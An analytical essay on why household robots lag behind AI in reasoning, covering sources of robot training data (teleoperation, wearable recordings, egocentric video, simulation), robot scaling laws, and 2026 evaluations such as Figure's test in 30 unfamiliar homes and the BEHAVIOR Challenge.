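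Robots learned to sprint before they learned to hammer, which is hard to reconcile with the evolutionary explanation. Animals have walked and run for hundreds of millions of years, while hands that make tools are only a few million years old. If a long evolutionary history made a skill hard to build, robots should have learned to hammer first. The opportunity to practise each skill predicts the order better.

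| Skill | How a machine can practise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Games against itself under exact rules | Superhuman play |
| Mathematical proof | Lean checks every attempt | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Running | In simulation, with a small sim-to-real gap | 100 m in 8.64 seconds, August 2026 |
| Holson's first household challenges | Mostly on physical robots | 52% success rate, December 2025 |
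| Law, architecture, sales | Mostly with real people | AI in use, but no transformation of the work |

### Mistakes that injure

A chatbot's user can read a wrong answer and ignore it, but a robot's mistake has usually done its damage by the time anyone notices. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds and hand hot coffee to frail residents, and warn that this will remain fiction without work on robot safety. Even standing still is risky for a legged robot, because most current models must balance actively and will fall if their motors stop.

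This argument is more about when robots will be allowed to use a skill than about when they will learn it, since a robot can safely make mistakes in a laboratory. Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from learning a skill to using it widely. Brooks first rode in one of Google's on a Californian freeway in 2012. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars now crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate, but by September 2026 it served only 11 cities, according to Understanding AI. A household robot is less likely than a car to kill someone, and a dropped T-shirt hurts nobody, so the delay should be much shorter for laundry than for lifting a person out of bed.

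### Did researchers pick the tasks?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. His article *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, describes a test that would take a sample of tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because they make good challenges. They also discuss tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web, because they make good products. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving out these tasks would make it look as if what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa, even if that did not hold for tasks in general.

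Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had raised a related objection six years before *Mind Children*. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), he called it a "myth" that reasoning is easy to automate and recognition hard. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers chose tasks that suited their tools. Those who wrote symbol-manipulating programs worked on games, puzzles and theorems, while those who preferred networks modelled on nerves worked on recognising letters and speech. Newell traced the myth to the symbol researchers' view that recognition was intellectually trivial.

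Narayanan adds that people once cited computer vision as an example of the paradox. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips quickly made object recognition far better, using ideas mostly from the 1980s. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about robots as well as false alarm about reasoning. Narayanan suspects that reasoning is hard where answers can't be verified quickly, as in law. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten months later fits that suggestion, since Lean could verify every step.

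Some readers defended Moravec in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One argued that the real contrast is between abstractions and physical things. A chess position fits in 32 bytes, since four bits are enough to record what is on each of the 64 squares, but no practical amount of data fully describes a flower. Another reader replied that Moravec never meant the claim to cover every task.

Narayanan's objection is strong against a general law but weaker against housework, because researchers did not choose the chores. People have to do them whether or not anyone in AI finds them interesting. The selection is on the intellectual side of the comparison, since mathematics is one of the fields where AI has done best. A half-reliable sock-turning robot looks hopelessly behind next to the Riemann hypothesis, but less so next to AI's record in sales or architecture.

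### Which gaps would close

A 2023 article in The Atlantic, quoted in the forum post *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, attributed robotics' slow progress partly to its having fewer people and resources than AI. That shortage is easing, as Brooks counts tens of billions of dollars of spending by large technology companies. Money pays for demonstrations and for fleets of robots that practise in parallel, so it should keep reducing the part of the lag caused by missing data and slow trials. Holson's first challenges were met this way.

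Better simulation would help more, because robots could then practice handling objects as easily as they now practice running. Rigid objects are the easiest to simulate, cloth and liquids are harder, and people are the hardest. On this argument, robots should become good at clearing away toys before laundry and cooking, and hands-on care should come last. AI that does research might speed up this sequence by building better simulators.

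Hardware costs are likely to remain an obstacle for longer. Computing became cheap because a digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing. Brooks notes that engineers could halve the current about 22 times, a roughly four-million-fold reduction, and the circuit still worked. A robot arm, however, has to be strong enough to lift a full pan. Brooks thinks today's machines are perhaps four times larger than they need to be, so shrinking them would cut their price by a factor of four at most. Robots may therefore learn to do the dishes well before most families can afford one.

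## How much data would a home robot need, and where could it come from?

Nobody knows how much data a capable home robot would need, because nobody has built one. The best-known estimate of the shortage compares robot data with the data used to train language models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a modern model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of data. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, collecting as much data for robots as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

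### Reworking the 100,000 years

The estimate converts tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, into reading time. One of Meta's Llama models learned from 15 trillion tokens, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Suppose that a token averages three-quarters of a word, and that someone reads 250 words a minute without ever sleeping:

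15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 a minute = 45 billion minutes = 750 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

Goldberg's figure is therefore the right order of magnitude, but it depends on the choice of language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (Potter 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The same assumptions give 15 million hours for it, or 1,700 years.

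The robot side of the comparison has changed faster. The table converts several collections into years of continuous recording.

| Collection | Hours | Played without a break | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2's demonstrations (2023) | about 390 | 16 days | Teleoperated robots |
| ABC-130K (June 2026) | 3,553 | 5 months | Teleoperated robots |
| Generalist (November 2025) | 270,000 | 31 years | Mostly people wearing recording devices |
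| Generalist (April 2026) | over 500,000 | 57 years | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M (November 2026) | 1 million, of which 100,000 public | 114 years | Video of people, with head and hand tracking |
| JD.com's target for 2028 | 10 million | 1,100 years | Video of people |

RT-2 learned from over 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates their total length at 390 hours, assuming each run lasted 10.7 seconds, the average in a large Chinese dataset. Even at a full minute each, the runs would total only about 2,200 hours. ABC-130K is the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks. The Californian company Generalist has published the largest figures for data that record hand movements directly.

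The data gap remains enormous if only recordings of robots count, but it is closing quickly if recordings of people count too. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, a rate at which reaching 750 million hours would take about 1,400 years. The Korean news article *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that a single American customer of the video-analysis firm Twelve Labs was asking it to process at least 7.3 million hours a year for robot training. At that rate, the same total would take about a century.

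### Why the comparison with text can mislead

Reading time is an odd unit for robot data. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of robot data at ABC-130K's control rate (30 steps a second, with 14 joint values per step) contains about 1.5 million numbers, not counting camera images. Most of those numbers are nearly redundant, since an arm hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second. Neither count measures how much a policy can learn from the hour.

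People also learn housework from far less data. Someone aged 20 has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of Generalist's collection, and most of those hours had nothing to do with housework. People have the advantage of touch and can choose what to try next, but their example shows that learning housework doesn't inherently require 750 million hours. A model pretrained on web data also needs robot data mainly to learn the movements.

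Repetitive data and footage of unrelated work also make the shortage worse than the totals suggest. Web text varies from page to page, but *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that collectors at one training ground in Shandong repeat a single sequence of actions more than a thousand times in one scene. Much of the new video comes from factories, and a thousand hours of footage of people sewing trousers contains little about unloading a dishwasher.

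Estimates of how much data is needed vary tenfold, even from the same person. Yao Maoqing heads Mifeng, a Chinese company that sells robot data, so he has an interest in demand for it. The newsletter's analysis cites his estimate that a robot model as generally capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would take about 100 million hours of data. In an interview in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026), he expected 10 million hours to bring a model close to that level and 100 million to reach artificial general intelligence.

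### Teleoperation

A model that learns from teleoperated demonstrations takes one moment of a recording and predicts the next movement. Software then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. Potter explains that the great advantage of these demonstrations is that every movement comes from the robot that will later have to make it.

The great drawback of teleoperation is that each robot needs at least one person, working in real time. The Shandong site has 33 collectors for 31 robots. Collectors have to repeat any run that fails inspection. He He, a vice-president at the technology arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, told Zhang that a year earlier eight hours of teleoperation had produced one hour of usable data.

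*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* uses press reports on AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, to estimate the cost of collecting an hour of robot data. A reporter saw one busy station record about 36 minutes of data in a day. At that pace, wages and wear on the robot come to 740–890 yuan per usable hour, or about $110–130. Across the whole facility, however, output averaged less than seven minutes per robot per day, which raises the cost to 3,990–4,800 yuan, or $590–710. The data sells for 500–1,000 yuan an hour. The range of estimates is wide because the reports conflict, and even the lower estimate leaves out premises and quality checks. Collecting 100 million hours at the busy station's pace would take about 450,000 robots working every day for a year.

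Teleoperation also records clumsy work, because operators usually cannot feel what the robot touches and so move slowly. Potter doubts that the method yields good data for dexterous tasks. In *HuGE*, a study of humanoid training, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that joints sometimes overheated during recording and shut the robot down.

A large amount of data doesn't guarantee competence either, and how developers use data can evidently matter as much as the amount. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which contains 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks on an inexpensive two-armed robot. Before that, they trained six model designs on the same 7,000 hours of robot data and ran each on three tasks, 50 times per task. Average success across the tasks ranged from 0% to 33%, depending on the design. The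 best success rate was 35% for loading plates into a tabletop rack and 2% for turning mugs the right way up.

### Gloves and hand-held grippers

Collecting data is cheaper without the robot. A collector can do the task with a handheld gripper like the robot's, fitted with a camera. Others wear gloves or exoskeletons that restrict them to robot-like movements. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that companies in China pay about 20 yuan ($3) an hour for such work in shops, factories and homes. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that finished data collected without robots sells for 100–300 yuan an hour.

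This method preserves the speed of a person's movements and the path of the gripper. It leaves out the robot's arm, so a collector may reach into a cupboard at an angle that the robot's elbow doesn't allow. It records force only if the device measures it.

The strongest evidence for wearables comes from Generalist's *GEN-1*, which introduces a model whose general training used half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people and no robot data. Generalist then trained the model on about one hour of robot data for each new task. The table compares the new model with the company's previous one, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that skipped the general training.

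| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results show that training on a wide range of human movement helps a model control a robot it has never controlled before. The step to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also changed the training methods and let the model learn from its own attempts. All three tasks are repetitive workbench jobs, such as folding the same kind of box 200 times, whereas the work in a family's kitchen is different every time. Generalist also acknowledges that it could not reach these rates on every task it tried.

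### Video from people's own point of view

The cheapest recordings, which roboticists call egocentric video, need only a camera on someone's head. 易 describes a sewing-machine operator whose factory paid her an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear one at work. JD.com plans to enlist up to 600,000 people for its 10 million hours, including residents of a neighbourhood who film their own chores, according to Rest of World. In the United States, the start-up Shift offered on May 28, 2026 to clean any New York apartment for free. Its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and Understanding AI reports that the company planned to sell the recordings to robot developers.

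Figure started earlier, when *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes, to film people going about their day in them. Using only this video and no robot demonstrations, Figure trained its Helix model to walk a robot through cluttered rooms to a place that someone named, such as the fridge. The model learned just locomotion, though, so it had to output only how fast to move and turn. Figure has since reported how human video affected its robots' performance on chores in 30 homes.

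In 2026 Figure began using an app called Index to pay people to film their housework. By late August, users had uploaded 16 million videos and received $15 million, or about 94 cents a video, according to 张. 易 reports that they had uploaded 37.5 million videos by October.

An unnamed industry expert, cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, estimated that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to film and 500–700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, video costs nearly as much as teleoperation at its most efficient. Data prepared to one customer's requirements is also hard to resell. NVIDIA's release of 100,000 hours and a collection of the same size from the data company Lightwheel, which Paxton (2026) presents in *Ep#102*, may spare smaller developers some of the expense.

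Video also leaves out much of what a robot needs, including joint forces, touch and the limits of a particular robot's motors (O'Shei 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Hand tracking makes it easier to translate a person's movement into a robot's, but it doesn't show how tightly the person was gripping. By Goldberg's count, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but it has no tracking data.

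HuGE shows how much work it takes to turn recordings of people into training data for robots. Liu and colleagues trained models for the Unitree G1 humanoid on about 1,350 hours of human recordings, 320 hours of data from simulated robots and 420 hours from real ones. The human recordings contain no motor readings, so the team replayed each movement on a simulated G1 and used its joint angles instead. For a final test, in which the robot had to pick up a cola bottle, walk to a bin and crouch to drop the bottle in, they also replaced the human arms in the video with robot arms.

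With 110 robot demonstrations, the G1 succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts. Adding 400 unedited human demonstrations raised this to 18, and editing the arms in those demonstrations raised it to 20. If human video made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as wide as 13 to 20 about 12% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not firm. In simulation, more human video helped two of the three model designs. The third got worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a flaw in how it received information about the robot's posture. All three failed at least 85% of the time on the DoubleDesk task, and the team suggests adding data from robot arms to improve fine grasping.

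Larger experiments have had similar results. 易 reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video, which raised its average progress through 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, another model that benefited from human video, still needed matched recordings of people and robots doing the same tasks, and then further training on robot data. Human video seems to reduce the need for robot data but not eliminate it.

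### Simulation

Simulated practice requires only computing time and the labour of building the virtual world. According to Understanding AI, Figure's engineers teach a robot to walk by making a virtual copy of it, letting the copy attempt to walk millions of times and scoring every attempt. Training then reinforces whatever earned a higher score. Developers also simulate thousands of terrains, so that a real floor is one more variation. The start-up Skild trained a model in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the legs in half.

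The same method fails for hands. A robot that moves at random will stumble forward now and then, which training can reward, but it will practically never drive in a nail. Developers can award points for partial steps, such as touching the hammer, but they must design those points separately for each task. In the 2017 hammer experiment, a simulated hand needed 50 hours of training with such points, but only about six when it started from 25 human demonstrations. Training robots to handle objects in simulation therefore tends to need human recordings too.

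Goldberg attributes the wide sim-to-real gap in manipulation to the physics of contact. When fingers hold an object, the contact points keep shifting, the surfaces bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Different chores are hard for different reasons. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, several edges touch at once, and a tiny misalignment makes the plug jam. A towel can bend at every point, and its folds press and rub against one another. Food changes as the robot works on it. A tomato squashes, splits and sticks to the knife, and the next one may be riper.

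The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, tested whether variety alone could overcome the gap between simulation and reality. It generated 5,704 hours of simulated demonstrations in 94,200 virtual environments, an average of less than four minutes in each, and also varied details such as the robot's cameras. A physical robot using the resulting policy could do several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The team used only rigid objects and objects with hinges or similar joints, which simulators handle well. The open problems it named were fitting one object into another and handling cloth, rope, food and liquids, which make up a large share of cooking and laundry.

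Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, believes enough variety can close the gap, and Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, holds a similar view. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed do not share their optimism. Few dispute a more modest use of simulation, which is that researchers can discard weak designs before spending robot time on them. Allshire and colleagues recorded 400 hours of teleoperation in simulation, trained policies on it together with the real recordings, and found that success in simulation rose and fell with success on the physical robot.

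### More hours, or more homes?

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a scaling law for robots, a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its data grows. Generalist trained copies of a model on different amounts of data, tuned each for the same tasks and measured how far its predicted movements strayed from what people actually did. The error L followed the curve

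L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in the general training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. With α at 0.5, for example, halving the error takes four times as much data. With α at 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as much. Small models stopped benefiting early, so the curve holds only for models that are large enough.

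The law is a reason to collect more data, and one heading in the announcement reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". But the law predicts errors in movement, and a small error at the wrong moment can still break a plate. Generalist found that success rates on physical robots rose with more general training, but the best rates, up to 99%, also required more than 550 hours of practice data for the specific tasks. Collecting that much data is plausible for a factory that packs phones all day, but not for each chore in each family's home.

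Generalist also concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume, based on a comparison of eight training sets from different suppliers. Some sets covered specific tasks, while in others the collectors did whatever they liked. With one supplier, the open-ended data produced prediction errors about 1% lower than the task-specific data. The best and worst of the eight sets differed by less than 5%. Combining two of the sets gave a higher error than either one alone, though it did better on another measure. The announcement doesn't give the hours in each set, so the comparison cannot separate variety from volume. A cleaner test would compare training on data from ten homes with training on the same number of hours from a thousand homes, then try the robot in homes that supplied no data.

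The case for variety rests more on reasoning than on such tests. After a hundred hours in one kitchen, another hour teaches a robot little about the handles and cupboards in the next. Beijing's largest robot training centre built full-scale copies of settings including homes and elder-care facilities, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Operators there record the same rooms every day, however accurate the copies are. Paying people by the hour can also lead to repetitive footage from real homes. Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province, films her chores for six hours a day and told Rest of World that all the cleaning has left her apartment spotless. A robot trained on such footage will mostly see people wiping surfaces that are already clean.

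### Robots that must be useful first

Robots already working in homes could supply the best data, because they would record it with their own bodies in the homes where they work, and nobody would have to be paid extra to collect it. Ten thousand home robots, each working three hours a day, would record about 11 million hours a year, more than JD.com hopes to gather in two years. Better data would improve the robots, and more families would buy them, which would produce still more data. Pathak calls getting started a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need a great deal of data to become useful, but people won't let them work until they are useful.

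Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, builds parcel-sorting machines that combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicitly calculating an arm's path. A few times an hour a machine drops a parcel, and a person steps in. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi then used to teach robots stacking. Waymo's robotaxis improve in the same way. Both businesses began with a task whose surroundings stay much the same, and few household tasks are like that. Parcel-sorting data should be more useful for putting away groceries than for folding shirts.

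Other companies send robots into homes before the robots can do the housework. Daniel Wang, who lives in Beijing, paid 149 yuan, or $22, for a three-hour visit from a humanoid developed by the Shenzhen company X Square Robot. It spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging shoes. Its main job was to collect data, and a human housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores. Some companies instead have remote operators control the robots in customers' homes. In both cases, people still do much of the housework that is supposed to fund the data collection.

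Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that expecting teleoperation and egocentric video to produce robots that work anywhere is "not a super-crazy idea", but "very unproven". Data collection has also become one of the main markets for humanoids. Leju, a Chinese manufacturer, sold 577 of its Kuavo robots in 2025, and 45% of the revenue came from buyers who wanted them for collecting data.

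## How well do the best robots do in a home they have never seen?

In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes that had supplied none of their training data, and the robots completed 56% of their attempts at three chores. The company designed and ran the test itself. Tests designed by outsiders have mostly used simulators or tabletops. In the best-known simulated test, a strong entry completed about a quarter of its chores.

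### Figure's 30 homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Adcock. The robots had to put scattered toys into a basket, fold towels and make a bed. 박 (2026) explains the design in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programming forum based on the company's own write-up.

Figure trained one policy for each chore on data from other places, then used it unchanged in all 30 homes. Only the rooms and objects were new. Before the test, an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for those chores. The robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

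Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, and messed up the beds. Figure gave no partial credit in its headline results. A towel folded but left out of the basket counted as a failure, and so did any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety. Figure ran two versions of each policy, only one of which had first trained on Index, the company's collection of videos of people at work.

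| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit | Success without Index | Success with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Fold all four and put them in the basket | 3 min per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying the living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 min per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Put both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed and flatten the duvet | 1 min per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
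| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the version without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. If all 420 attempts were independent, the true success rate for the version with Index would probably be between 52% and 61%. The real range is wider because about 14 attempts took place in each home, and a robot that can't get round a bed in one home will fail there repeatedly.

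The jump from 8% to 56% doesn't show how much better Index is than the usual starting point. The weaker version started from random numbers and had learned only its one chore, whereas most developers start from a model pretrained on web data, as Figure did with Helix 02. A comparison with Helix 02 is slightly more informative. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data beforehand, and it needed half as much data for the chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

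爱范儿 also reports that the evaluation was blind and that none of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. The low share is meant to show that the robots had not simply seen an enormous amount of towel folding. But if it applied to the 16 million videos uploaded by late August, there could still be about 300,000 videos of a single chore.

Others in the industry disputed that the model generalises at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too strong, because a policy that makes two-thirds of the beds it has never seen before has learned something that carries over between bedrooms. But the test did not measure how the robot does at chores it was never taught, and Figure picked all three chores itself. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) points out that Figure does not claim to have solved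 general humanoid robotics.

Figure also published about four hours of video. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) describes clips in which the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, after a person handed it the basket, and spent more than five minutes on four towels.

### Physical Intelligence and Holson's list

Physical Intelligence had been working on unfamiliar homes for longer. When it announced its *π0.5* model in April 2025, the company described getting even a simple task right in a new setting as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged that the company's models could fold laundry and tidy up in new homes with reasonable reliability, and rated these the two household tasks closest to real use.

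They also looked at cleaning a kitchen, cooking, watering plants and taking out the trash, and found almost no evidence that a robot could do these tasks in a new home. Even for laundry and tidying, some problems remained unsolved, such as working the controls of an unfamiliar appliance.

Physical Intelligence reports that its newer model, π0.7, can follow instructions in unseen places, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. It also let a robot fold laundry without any examples of that robot doing so. Outsiders who try these models on their own equipment get uneven results, as the KnowBody trials of π0.5 showed.

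Benjie Holson's challenges have the advantage that an outsider chose them. He wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that people really care about robots doing their chores, and that the World Humanoid Robot Games were disappointing in this respect. He also warned against reading too much into videos of robots folding laundry, because basic folding suits current techniques and a robot that can fold shirts may not be able to do much else. The same caution applies to Figure's test, since folding towels was one of its three chores.

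Physical Intelligence's robots had a 52% success rate on Holson's first list, working at a quarter to a tenth of human speed. That is close to Figure's 56%, but the test was easier because the robots did not have to work in a new home. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks, and there was no evidence that it could open another door.

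Robots have become faster since. The Chinese company Star Moving Era beat Physical Intelligence on three of the challenges in April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Its robot peeled an orange by hand 35% faster, used a key 25% faster, and turned a sock inside out 30% faster after training on 32% fewer examples.

Holson's harder list had no known solutions by September. Figure's robots may have come close on one item that month, making a bed, although Holson's conditions may differ from Figure's. More tests that companies do not control are planned. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* says its author is working with NIST, the US standards institute, on a set of humanoid challenges for a conference in Santa Clara on December 6–9, 2026.

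### A hundred chores chosen by someone else

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual competition in simulated homes. Its organisers choose the chores, which range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and every team controls the same robot, which has wheels and two arms.

The 2026 edition had 100 chores, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains its rules. Teams receive 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each chore, about 1,950 hours across all chores, or just under six minutes per demonstration. A robot may take up to one and a half times as long as the average demonstration. Its score is the fraction of the chore's conditions it meets, so a robot that puts three of four required items in the fridge would score 0.75.

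Their entry came ninth and was the only one in the top ten from an independent team. It scored 0.446 and fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. That is half Figure's rate in real homes, but the two rates measure different things. Figure prepared a separate policy for each of three chores, while this entry used one learned model for most of a list of 100. But the simulated robot never had to handle real cloth, real friction or a camera pointed at a sunny window.

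Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 competition with a score of 0.260 on 50 chores. The chores took 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest took about 14, according to the team's paper on that entry, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). In 2026 the team's learned policy scored 0.371 on the same 50 chores, despite a tighter time limit. Most of the year's work went into training the model for longer and more efficiently.

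The runner-up in 2025, described in *Openpi Comet* (2025), scored 0.2514 and completed 22 of the 50 chores at least once. It can't have completed them every time, since that would have given a score of at least 0.44.

General models have started to beat trained policies on part of this test. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the 100 chores to GPT-6 Astra, which practised on training versions of each chore and started every test attempt from a saved copy of that practice session. It averaged 0.639 on these chores, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. They chose these 14 because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller, or reversed, on the rest. Astra is also slow. A physical robot that waited 40 seconds for each decision, as in Galbot's walking test, might need hours for a six-minute chore.

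Outsiders find it harder to test physical robots, because two laboratories rarely have the same arm, table and lighting. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that any laboratory can copy for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a photographer's light box, and software overlays a reference picture on the camera image so that people can put every object in the right place. Each policy gets 150 attempts at tasks like those in its training data and 120 at altered ones. For example, a policy trained to fold pink and yellow towels might have to fold a blue one. Separately built copies of the set-up gave consistent results. A light box is much more controlled than an unfamiliar home, but a similar shared procedure for homes would let outsiders check a figure like 56%.

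### How many chores would fail in a week?

A family cares more about how often it has to finish the robot's work than about the robot's success rate. A chore of n steps, like Figure's dishwasher run with its 61 actions, succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the chore. A 20-step chore therefore succeeds about 82% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, and about 36% of the time if each step works 95% of the time.

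Robots can also detect an error and try again. Suppose the robot detects 80% of its errors and its second try is as likely to succeed as its first. A step that works 95% of the time on the first try then still fails in 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.2% of cases. The table applies both calculations to a household that gives its robot three 20-step chores a day, or 21 a week.

| Each step succeeds | Chores completed | Failures a week | Chores completed with repairs | Failures a week with repairs |
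|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 | 79% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 3.8 | 96% | 0.9 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.4 | 99.6% | 0.1 |

A robot that makes an error in one step out of 20 but usually repairs it does almost as well as one that makes an error in one step out of 100 and never repairs it. But a robot has to notice an error to repair it, and models such as GPT-6 Astra often can't tell whether a physical task is complete. Some errors, such as breaking a glass, can't be repaired at all.

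Figure's 56% success rate already includes some chores in which the robot corrected its own mistakes. In one video, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. At that rate, about nine of 21 chores a week would fail.

Working backwards with the same formula gives a rough estimate of how often Figure's robots succeed at each step. If a robot puts away all of about 14 toys in 40% of its attempts, and its success with each toy is independent of the others, it must succeed with about 94% of them (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4). Without Index, it would succeed with 81%. The corresponding rates for towels are 89% with Index and 54% without it. So the robot was probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, and tidying had the lowest success rate because it involved so many toys. In a house with three toys on the floor, the same robot would finish about 82% of the time.

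Rivière and Denain think that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market. To tidy away all 14 toys in 90% of attempts, Figure's robot would have to succeed with about 99.2% of them, making about one-eighth as many errors as it does now. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking systems are already over 99% reliable, perhaps 99.9%, but those systems work in surroundings that stay the same.

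Strict scoring may make the robots look less useful than they are. A robot that puts away 13 toys and leaves one under the sofa fails Figure's test, but it still saves a parent from picking up 13 toys. However, if the family has to check every room afterwards, the robot is less useful than the number of toys it put away suggests.

An average success rate for each chore also doesn't show how results differ between homes. A rate of 56% could mean that the robot succeeds about half the time in every home, or that it nearly always succeeds in about half the homes and nearly always fails in the rest. The second robot would be far easier to sell, because a buyer could find out within a week whether it worked in their home.

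### Why an hour is harder than five minutes

All these tests use short chores, but Americans who clean or do laundry on a given day spend more than an hour on it, on average. A robot that completes a six-minute chore 56% of the time would complete ten such chores in a row about once in 330 tries. Even at 90% per chore, it would complete ten in a row only about a third of the time.

Long chores are much harder when each step depends on the ones before it. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut film in which a Figure humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor belt for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%. A mistake with one package did not affect the next. Picking up toys is similar, so robots may be able to do an hour of it fairly soon.

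Errors build up in these chores, so the probability of success at each step drops as the chore goes on, instead of staying at p as in the formula above. A learned policy works best in situations that resemble its demonstrations. If it grips a pan slightly off-centre, the pan hangs at an angle that the demonstrators rarely produced, the next movement is a little worse, and the pan ends up in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

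Long chores also require memory, because the same view can call for different actions at different stages. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, lists this as a difficulty alongside accumulating errors. A closed microwave with a bag of popcorn inside looks much the same before and after heating, so a policy that chooses its next movement from the current camera images alone can't determine whether to press the button or open the door.

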